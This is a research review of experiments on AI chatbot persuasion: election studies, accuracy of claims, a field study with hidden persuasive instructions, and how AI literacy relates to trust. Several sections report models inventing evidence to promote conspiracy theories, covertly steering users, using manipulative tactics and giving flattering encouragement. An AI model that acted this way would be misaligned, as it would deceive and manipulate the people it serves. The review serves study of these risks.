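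However, the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims that resulted from them. An instruction to supply facts could also make a model sound more confident or more knowledgeable. The estimated correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but plausible values ranged from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were only eight instructions to compare. The effect of answering each objection has been tested even less well. Chats were more persuasive than fixed messages, but they were longer as well as better targeted, so length may explain some of the difference.

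It doesn't seem to matter much who appears to be supplying the facts. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, tested whether a chatbot's arguments against conspiracy theories worked because they came from an AI. The arguments also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University article (Waldron, 2026). A reputation for machine objectivity therefore can't fully explain why the arguments worked, at least among adults arguing about facts.

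### Three elections, with and without facts

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by removing facts from the chatbots' arguments. The chatbots argued for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (*Artificial intelligence*, the publisher's press release, Nature Asia, 2025).

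In an experiment with 2,306 people in the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a hundred-point scale. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points according to Waldron, but by 2.3 according to Czarnek in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. These effects are small, though the 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of television-style advertisements in earlier American campaigns.

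The effects were much larger in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, where chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points. When the researchers stopped the model from citing facts and data, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland. Forbidding facts may also make a chatbot vague or evasive, which could explain some of the drop. These results are still the best evidence for the information account, because the researchers directly controlled whether the model used facts.

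Americans may have moved less because most of them had probably already heard nearly everything about Trump. In Massachusetts, the same team tested persuasion on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which few voters are likely to have had firm views. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that effects there reached double digits. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about.

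Follow-up results suggest that most of the change from one conversation disappears within weeks and a small part survives for months. About a third of the effect in the American experiment remained more than a month later. In the levers experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. Five to ten months after the later contests with debaters, about 15% of the models' effect remained. These figures come from different models and topics, so they don't show a single rate of decline.

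### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used one AI system to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations and another, with web search, to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

The most persuasive conditions produced less accurate claims. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. Newer models were not necessarily more accurate. The share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, which was released more than two years later.

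The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training, instruction and use of personal data. These conversations moved people 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions, and moved those who had initially disagreed by 26.1 points. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6 across all conditions, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. A conversation with the most persuasive version would therefore contain roughly seven false or doubtful claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

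False claims don't appear to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across conditions, inaccurate claims had no additional effect after controlling for the total number of claims. David Rand, an author of both the levers and the election papers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that needs a huge number of facts will eventually run out of good ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute offers the same explanation, but only as a possibility, in *How do AI models persuade?*, its account of the levers experiments.

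In the election experiments, most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those arguing for the right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to facts. A person who gives a chatbot that instruction may therefore not know that it is spreading falsehoods.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If the number of claims matters more than their truth, a model should be about as good at talking people into false beliefs as out of them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, with 3,996 Americans in four experiments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. Fact-checking classified about 91% of the theories as false.

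In the first experiment, the team used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a hundred-point scale when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions, and it complied in 97% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

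There was no control group, so these figures are changes from before to after the conversation. The lack of a control group probably matters little, because earlier experiments with the same design found almost no change among people who chatted about something unrelated. Participants had chosen theories that they half believed, so the results may not apply to people who are sure one way or the other.

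Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it much less persuasive when it argued for the theory, but not when it argued against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against it lowered belief by 11.0. The drop was partly because in about 15% of conversations the model did not promote the theory as instructed, and often argued against it instead. When it did comply, it kept about 64% of its earlier effect.

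That remaining effect matters because only about 6% of the claims were plainly false. A model can mislead people by choosing true facts that look suspicious together and leaving out the context, a tactic psychologists call paltering. A fact-checker reading such a conversation line by line may find nothing to correct.

The fourth experiment compared newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theory or argued against it, so belief fell by 14.0 points among people assigned to hear it promoted. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, but three of the four had not. A model's successors may not behave the same way, and a government that runs its own model may not want it to resist.

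Two other findings are more encouraging. After each conversation promoting a theory, a second chat corrected the false claims, and belief fell below its starting level. The participant worried about aircraft ended at 10%. But outside an experiment, few people receive a point-by-point correction minutes after being misled. In the fourth experiment, participants also drafted social media posts about their theory. Conversations against the theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it, while conversations in favour had little effect on sharing. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, which would also make the harm harder to see.

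### Emotional and covert pressure

True facts can be used to manipulate, since a selection of them can mislead as badly as a lie. Manipulation can also use guilt, flattery or fear, but there is less evidence so far that models do this well. In the election experiments, emotional appeals were less common than facts and less persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality during appeals for charity. Both changed how much people trusted the chatbot or felt it had empathy, but neither consistently changed how much they gave.

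Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested covert pressure on 233 people. Participants talked with a chatbot about hypothetical decisions that were either financial, such as what to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. Some chatbots had a hidden aim of steering the person towards a harmful option, and some of those also had a list of psychological tactics. People moved towards harmful options more often with either kind of manipulative chatbot than with a neutral one, and the list of tactics made no clear difference.

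This doesn't show whether pressure works better than information, because no group talked to a chatbot that relied on facts alone. The topics also differ, and evidence is more useful in an argument about railways than in deciding whether to forgive a friend. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues warn that storytelling and deep canvassing may have done poorly only because a model was using them, perhaps because people regard AI as less empathetic. Someone who considers a companion chatbot a friend may not see AI that way, and a nine-minute conversation about public policy with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor test of how persuasive such a friend could be.

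### Why researchers disagree about personalisation

The evidence that personalisation makes a model more persuasive is mixed. In the levers experiments, some models received the participant's first answer and the reasons for it, and others also had nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI. This information added only 0.4 points on average to an effect of 8.5, and never more than one point however the model used it. Argyle and colleagues likewise found no clear gain from customised messages. However, Matz and colleagues (2024), cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), found in four studies with 1,788 participants that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones. The GPT-4 debates also seemed to show a clear advantage for personalisation, until a correction reduced it to just short of statistical significance.

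Part of the disagreement is about what counts as tailoring. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) separates three kinds. A message can signal that it is meant for you, for instance by using your name. It can give you information about yourself, such as how your drinking compares with other people's. Or it can address whatever is stopping you from changing, so that a smoker who fears gaining weight gets a different argument from one who doubts that he can quit. Most experiments on persuasion have given the model details such as a person's age and political party, which does not guarantee that its messages will be tailored in any of these ways.

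The measured benefit of a personal profile also depends on what it is compared with. In a chat, people soon tell the model why they disagree, even if it starts with no personal data. The 0.4 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the listener. A profile could help more when messages are fixed. Some experiments also compare well-matched messages with badly matched ones, which exaggerates the benefit. Caffier and colleagues found that donation appeals written for the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than general appeals, but correctly matched ones did not consistently do better.

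A deeper reason to expect small effects is that tailoring can only work if people respond differently to the same message, as Salvi and colleagues note. If an argument persuades both a nurse and a retired engineer, knowing which of them is listening does not help much. The levers results suggest that British adults respond fairly similarly to political arguments. They are weaker evidence about a five-year-old, who would need a different message altogether, or about a chatbot that has kept a record of a teenager's worries for a year. The research is also at an early stage. Only one of the studies in Hölbling and colleagues' 2025 review had explicitly used personalisation.

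### A hypothesis about the three groups

If models persuade mainly through claims the listener can't check at the time, people should be easier to mislead when they know less about the subject or have fewer other sources. This is still a hypothesis, because none of the experiments above randomly varied what participants already knew or whether they could look things up, and all the participants were adults in democracies.

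The effect on children may depend on their age. A 14-year-old who asks about a diet can follow the argument but may know too little to notice what is missing from it. A 6-year-old might not be able to follow 25 claims, so they could fail to persuade her when a friendly voice would succeed.

For people who know little about AI, the risk of being misled depends largely on what kind of knowledge protects them. A doctor who doesn't know how chatbots work could still recognise a false claim about a medicine, while a programmer could miss it. But the programmer might know that models can make up precise figures, and so check a figure before acting on it.

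The hypothesis is most worrying for people under authoritarian rule, because a government can control both the chatbot and the sources that might contradict it. People would then not get the corrections that worked so well in the conspiracy experiments. A censor might not need the chatbot to lie, since selected facts are enough to mislead people who can't find the rest. But people who have learned to distrust official information may discount such claims, however many there are.

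## Evidence from ordinary use: how much persuasion reaches people

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic, but most questions people ask chatbots at home have nothing to do with politics. Anyone who wanted to persuade people through an everyday chatbot would have to wait for a suitable conversation or bring the subject up. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot to test how effective waiting would be.

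### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The platform worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, file uploads and voice. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. People who already used another chatbot could provide that chatbot's written description of their preferences. For the first four weeks, participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip, so they would be used to the assistant before any persuasion began.

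Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group, of 1,422, used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without those instructions. The remaining 632 also used the chatbot without the instructions, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the closing survey, eight weeks later. Everyone received $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

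In the hidden instructions, the researchers told the model to add one or two sentences for or against a basic income when a conversation was about subjects such as jobs, money, taxes or automation. The model could do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. Someone who asked for help with a budget after losing a job might get a useful budget, followed by a remark that regular payments from the state would make periods without work easier to survive. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions.

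Even so, the argument reached people slowly. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. That raised the share to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

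The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. Each effect is relative to people who had neither.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the share taking the chatbot's side on payments of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Words in sentences naming basic income, in a typical conversation | 54 | 212 |

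The 0.034 figure was barely statistically significant, and the change of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. Surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign that the effect was growing.

### Why so little got through

Low exposure explains part of the gap. The 0.034 SD effect is an average over everyone assigned to the hidden arguments, including the 40% who never encountered one. If those people did not change at all, the effect on the others was 0.034 divided by 0.60, or about 0.057 SD. Velez and colleagues get 0.068 SD because they divide by 51 percentage points, the amount by which the hidden instructions raised the share of people who received an argument for the assigned side. Both figures are less than a fifth of the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation. If everyone exposed had moved that far, the average would have been about 0.22 SD, more than six times what the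 researchers found.

The brevity of each mention probably explains much of the rest. Exposed participants had an average of three to five conversations that mentioned basic income, so they may have read nearly as many words naming it in total as people did in the open chat. But a passing remark at the end of a reply about budgeting doesn't answer objections, and the reader may skip it. Seeing more of these remarks didn't seem to change people's views more, either. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for such remarks received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their views moved no further than the bottom third's.

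Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the time of the survey. Among people who had an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those who received it was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. However, this group was small and not randomly chosen.

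Hidden persuasion worked much better when the conversation was about the right subject from the start, so secrecy doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In a side experiment during the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had similar hidden instructions to present social media favourably. That group's attitudes moved 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD of that remained three weeks later.

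A chatbot could raise its subject more often, but people would be more likely to notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon reported it. Participants noticed a difference even with the restrained instructions that Velez and colleagues used. They rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages, so it isn't certain that a company would lose many users this way.

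The experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual in some ways, because the policy was unfamiliar and participants were paid for ten conversations a week and prompted to talk about economics. It made persuasion harder in others, because nobody had trained the models to be more persuasive and participants had agreed at the start that they might see persuasive material. A determined company could also have slanted the sources the chatbot cited. The result is strong evidence against large effects from one quiet change to a chatbot's instructions, at least among American adults who can switch to another chatbot.

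### When nobody has told the model to persuade

Most chatbots presumably have no instruction to argue for a policy, but their answers can still lean one way. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is enough to change people's views. They asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Participants answered straight away on some topics, but on others they first discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes.

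The researchers picked models whose answers to survey questions leaned furthest to the left or right on each topic. They told the models either to argue for that side or only to stay on topic and behave naturally, and participants couldn't see which. Models told to argue for a side moved opinion 10.6 percentage points more than the same models did when behaving naturally. Models behaving naturally moved opinion by -0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate was precise enough to exclude the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The paper's average effect of 3.5 points across all the models comes entirely from those told to argue for a side.

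One likely reason is that unsteered models mostly give neutral replies in conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues also gave five newer models political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT, and other AI systems rated between 64% and 80% of the replies as neutral, depending on the model. A model can therefore give the liberal answer in a survey and still give a user both sides. The researchers leave open what happens when someone returns to the same slightly slanted assistant for years, which a three-minute chat can't show.

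*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited the language of five models in simulated conversations with users who wanted information or advice. The study used one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for 40 persuasive techniques in the replies. At least one appeared in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of highly rated human answers to the same questions on Reddit.

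The number largely reflects what the study counts as a technique. The most common was "logical appeal", found in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human ones. It was even more common, at 82%, in conversations based on a forum where people ask for simple explanations of how things work. A model that gives reasons, as a good teacher would, counts as using a persuasive technique. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades anyone. The users in their conversations were also simulated.

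Akbulut and colleagues looked for a narrower set of eight manipulative tactics, including guilt, fear and false urgency, in conversations with real people about public policy. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal and an instruction to use these tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. With the goal alone, 8.8% did. This shows that a model can use these tactics without being told to, but not how often a model without such a goal would use them.

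The audit's most useful finding may be that the models' techniques changed with the subject. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall, and the models also used more affirmation and compliments. Poungpeth and colleagues consider this arguably appropriate, but warn that it could confirm harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help. Such replies might persuade a distressed user that a bad plan is sensible, even though nobody intended to persuade her.

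### What a campaign would have to pay

A political campaign can't normally put hidden instructions into another company's chatbot, so it would have to attract voters to its own. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that this would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

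The estimates start from an experiment in which a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained after five weeks. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, a campaign needs 20 conversations to persuade one extra person. The researchers then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot:

| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
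|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies | $2.39 | $48 |

A three-minute video of a teacher supporting the policy had about the same lasting effect in the experiment, but participants had to watch it. Chen and colleagues assumed that the video would have 1% of that effect, or 0.05 percentage points, as an online advertisement. Persuading one voter would then take 2,000 viewings, which would cost $100 at 5 cents each.

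The conclusion that chatbots are cheaper depends heavily on that 1%. It was the lowest guess among the 12 experts the researchers consulted, and the median guess was 14%. At 14%, advertisements would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot estimates include no such reduction, even though Chen and colleagues noticed that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey participants did. If the chatbot also had only 14% of its measured effect, the $48 would become more than $340. Newer models are more persuasive, though, which would lower the cost. The estimates therefore don't settle which method is cheaper.

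Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would gain a campaign about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults, about half the country's total, might gain 57,000. The computing for a conversation costs about 5 cents, so a campaign would spend nearly all its money getting people to start one, even with a more persuasive model.

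### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at the University of Oxford, thinks such limits will hold for the foreseeable future. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is harder. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues likewise questioned whether people would choose to sit through the long, fact-filled conversations that worked best in their levers experiments. Conversations in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* lasted seven minutes on average, but the participants had signed up for a study.

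Usage records support the sceptics. According to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week, as participants in the field experiment did, would have two or three about politics in a year. Only 3% of the political conversations in the study ended in advice or a recommendation.

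The number of political conversations depends on what counts as politics. Velez and colleagues cite later figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026. Elections and voting made up 0.51% of American conversations, and requests for advice on how to vote made up 0.01%. But 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, which would be about 30 conversations a year for the same user. People who bring up politics are likely to be the most interested in it, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

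### Questions that users raise themselves

A small share of a very large number of conversations can still matter, and political questions become more common when people are about to decide. Free Systems estimate that holding a primary election in May raised the political share of a state's conversations by about 20%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a self-described liberal Democrat, torn over whom to support for mayor of Los Angeles, asked Claude for strategic voting options. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass. Nothing suggests that anyone had steered that answer, but someone who had would not have needed to wait for an opening or pay to reach her, because she had asked the chatbot for its opinion.

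Users give chatbots such openings far more often outside politics. On the platform in the field experiment, everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations, compared with 0.04% for abortion. In research cited by *Tailored to you*, people also reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

It is less clear whether steering works equally well on these subjects. Akbulut and colleagues had people divide an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. Gemini secretly favoured one fund, and people who talked to it were more likely to switch towards that fund than people who read one-sided information cards. They were also more likely to stake a small real bonus on their choice.

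In a similar task about invented food supplements, Gemini got more people to switch than the cards did only when it was told to use manipulative tactics. It was no better than the cards at getting them to give up part of their bonus for a trial. The sceptics' point about attention doesn't apply to someone who has asked how to invest her savings, but these results suggest that an effect found for one kind of advice may not hold for another.

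Familiarity could also make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some versions had access to earlier conversations or the person's survey answers, and others had neither. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personal information did. An assistant may therefore seem more trustworthy to people simply because they use it every day.

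People can feel close to a chatbot without being persuaded by it. Participants in the field experiment had four weeks to get used to their assistant, and their trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, but the hidden arguments still had little effect. People who trusted the platform more seemed to be persuaded somewhat more, by 0.060 SD compared with 0.021, but the difference could be due to chance. Results from three months of using an assistant for errands also may not reliably predict what happens when someone confides in one for several years.

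### Where these limits might fail

The field experiment's participants were adults who could ignore a remark about basic income, look it up elsewhere or use another chatbot. Other users may not have these options.

If a child talks to a companion chatbot every day about her friends, her appearance and what she eats, it may never have to wait for a chance to influence her. The effects of repeating the same idea every evening might add up for her, although they did not for adults. It is also unclear whether she would stop talking to the chatbot if she noticed that it was pushing her towards something.

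Adults who treat a chatbot as an authority and never ask it for reasons might be persuaded by a single sentence. They might notice a slant, or they might assume that the chatbot knows better.

A state that controls the only available assistant doesn't have to worry about users leaving for a competitor, so it could raise its favourite subjects in every conversation. There may be no one free to audit the answers and publish what they find. But people might avoid asking the assistant about politics if they thought the police could read their questions.

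## Experiments on which adults are moved most, and the role of AI literacy

A chatbot that moves people by 10 points on average may have moved everyone by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50 and the rest not at all. People who know little about AI seem likely to be among those moved most, but three claims about them are easy to confuse: that they use or welcome AI more, that they trust it more, and that it persuades them more. There is good evidence that they welcome it more, and mixed evidence about trust. Neither would prove that AI persuades them more, because someone can use a chatbot every day without changing her mind about anything.

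### Less knowledge, more enthusiasm

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in seven studies that people who understand AI less tend to want it more. Six of the studies measured literacy with multiple-choice tests, so overconfident people couldn't pass as knowledgeable. When the researchers surveyed 301 people, 64% predicted the opposite result. They also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, and all 36 chose people with high AI literacy.

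In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then saw a sample of ChatGPT's writing. They rated how much they would use such a tool for four assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student who got 10 questions right would give a rating about half a point higher than one who got 20 right. About 42% of the students failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

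Another study asked 401 online workers how often they had used AI tools over the previous six months. Those with lower test scores reported more frequent use. This is more surprising than the result for students, because using AI should teach people something about it. The pattern hardly changed when Tully and colleagues accounted for general knowledge and enthusiasm for new technology.

They also compared 27 countries and found that people were more positive about AI products in countries with less AI expertise. This evidence is weaker because the measure of expertise used data such as AI job titles and course enrolments, which are a poor guide to what ordinary people know.

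Tully and colleagues' explanation is that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who knows that a model learns patterns from text may be less amazed when it writes a love poem. This applies mainly to tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour. In an experiment with 1,006 people, those who scored low on AI literacy were keener than high scorers to let AI do such tasks, but less keen to let it do tasks that seemed to need only qualities that machines also have. If the same is true of everyday chatbot use, people with low AI literacy may be especially drawn to conversations about feelings and beliefs.

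Tully and colleagues suggest that businesses may benefit from aiming AI products at people with low AI literacy. In *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary for marketers, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) write that stressing the "magic" of AI can encourage people to adopt it but may also lead them to overestimate what it can do.

### Why enthusiasm isn't the same as trust

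People with low AI literacy seem to welcome AI despite having more doubts about it. In a study of 1,000 people, Tully and colleagues found that those who scored low on AI literacy rated AI as less capable than high scorers did, tended to think it less ethical, and were more afraid of its effect on humanity.

Comparing countries gives some evidence the other way. In countries with less AI expertise, more people agreed that they trusted companies using AI as much as other companies. But national averages don't show that the people who agreed were the ones who knew least about AI, and trusting a company is different from believing what its chatbot tells you.

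How people check AI's answers may matter more than how much they say they trust AI. In *Who says that's true?*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari watched 30 people with varied educational backgrounds use Google and a chatbot to resolve everyday dilemmas about science, health and food. With the chatbot, many people checked only whether it had accurately described the sources it showed them. Almost nobody challenged it, asked it for evidence or tried to find out why it had picked those sources. This kind of check would not catch a chatbot that misled people by selecting true facts.

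### Age, education and trust when the AI is wrong

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested whether some people are better than others at noticing that an answer is wrong when its explanation is convincing. Their 205 participants came from an American university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong.

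About two-thirds of the time, people said they had judged the answer by its explanation. In those cases, they rated right answers 4.59 on average and wrong ones 4.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most convincing explanations for wrong answers sounded like an expert, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional language were generally less convincing.

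The table shows how much less each group trusted wrong answers than right ones. A larger figure means the group was better at telling them apart.

| Group | Drop in trust when the answer was wrong (points) |
|---|---|
| Less formal education or some college | 0.19 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.56 |
| Master's degree | 0.59 |
| Doctorate or professional degree | 0.51 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 0.14, could be chance |
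| Aged 45 to 54 | 0.60 |
| Aged 55 to 64 | 0.57 |
| Aged 65 and over | 1.07 |
| High trust in AI beforehand | 1.17 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that people are most vulnerable if they are young, less educated or already trust AI. However, the people who already trusted AI did best by the measure in the table. Their average rating fell from 5.78 for right answers to 4.61 for wrong ones. Fan and colleagues call them vulnerable because 4.61 was still higher than the ratings other groups gave to wrong answers. A person who trusts AI a lot may notice that some answers are worse than others and still act on too many bad ones.

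The result for age contradicts the common assumption that older people are easier to mislead. Fan and colleagues cite earlier research in which older adults were also more sceptical of advice from AI. But general scepticism is not the same as the ability to spot a wrong answer, because a person who distrusts every answer rejects good advice as well as bad.

There are also reasons to doubt that age itself explains the result. The group aged 65 and over was small, and the workers from Mechanical Turk had each completed at least 500 earlier tasks. A 70-year-old who does online tasks for pay is probably very different from one who has just started using a chatbot. Many of the youngest participants may have been students who hadn't finished their degrees, in which case the results for age and education would partly describe the same people. Fan and colleagues compared the groups one trait at a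 time, so they can't separate the effects of age and education. It is therefore still unclear whether older people are more or less easily persuaded.

The experiment also measured how much participants trusted an answer. It could not show whether they changed their minds, because they did not give their own answer beforehand. Its closest measure of AI literacy was familiarity with AI. People with less experience seemed to keep more trust in wrong answers, but too few participants were complete novices or experts to confirm this.

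### When knowledge protects people

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured whether participants changed their answers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually a model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether right or wrong. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

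In the third of the four experiments, the last question for each of the 420 students was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often talking with the model persuaded them.

| Model's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
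| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much warier of a model that had been wrong. The others did not, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Outside an experiment, people rarely find out so quickly whether advice was good, and someone who follows a chatbot's tip about a pension may not find out for 20 years.

People's ratings of the model were also a poor guide to whether it would persuade them. In the first experiment, students gave a model that had been wrong four times in a row an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it persuaded 61% of them on the last question, which they had been unsure about. People who report low trust in AI in a survey may therefore still be persuaded by it.

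Jones and colleagues asked the students why the model had been wrong. The students thought it about equally likely that the model had simply made mistakes and that somebody had told it to argue for wrong answers. The second explanation was correct, and recognising that possibility is part of AI literacy.

The experiments also tested which personal traits predicted persuasion. In the first three, participants completed a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion, covering traits such as their attitude to advertising. People who scored one standard deviation above average were persuaded about 4 percentage points more often than average scorers, a small difference compared with the effect of learning the correct answers. Most of the link came from "need for cognition", or how much a person likes thinking hard, and people who liked it more were harder to persuade. However, participants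 filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, and those who had just given up several right answers may have described themselves as easier to persuade.

People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability started with more right answers but were no harder to persuade. This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' results. Their participants were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they said they had used their own knowledge, rating right answers 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47.

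The two results probably concern different kinds of knowledge. A person who says she used her own knowledge on a question may well have known the answer. Rating herself as good at physics is weaker evidence that she knows the answer to any one question. This explanation fits Jones and colleagues' estimate that a model could talk people out of a right answer 82% of the time if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident.

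Confidence is a risky protection, though. The questions were tricky, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who were confidently wrong were also slightly harder to correct than people who were unsure.

### Changing what people believe about the chatbot

Researchers can randomly change what people believe about a chatbot, even though they can't randomly assign people to be trusting. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) randomly varied such beliefs among 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, tried to change that view in a short conversation.

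Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the political party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read nothing beforehand, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw the stronger message. The share who completely reversed their view was 34% in the first group and 22% in the second.

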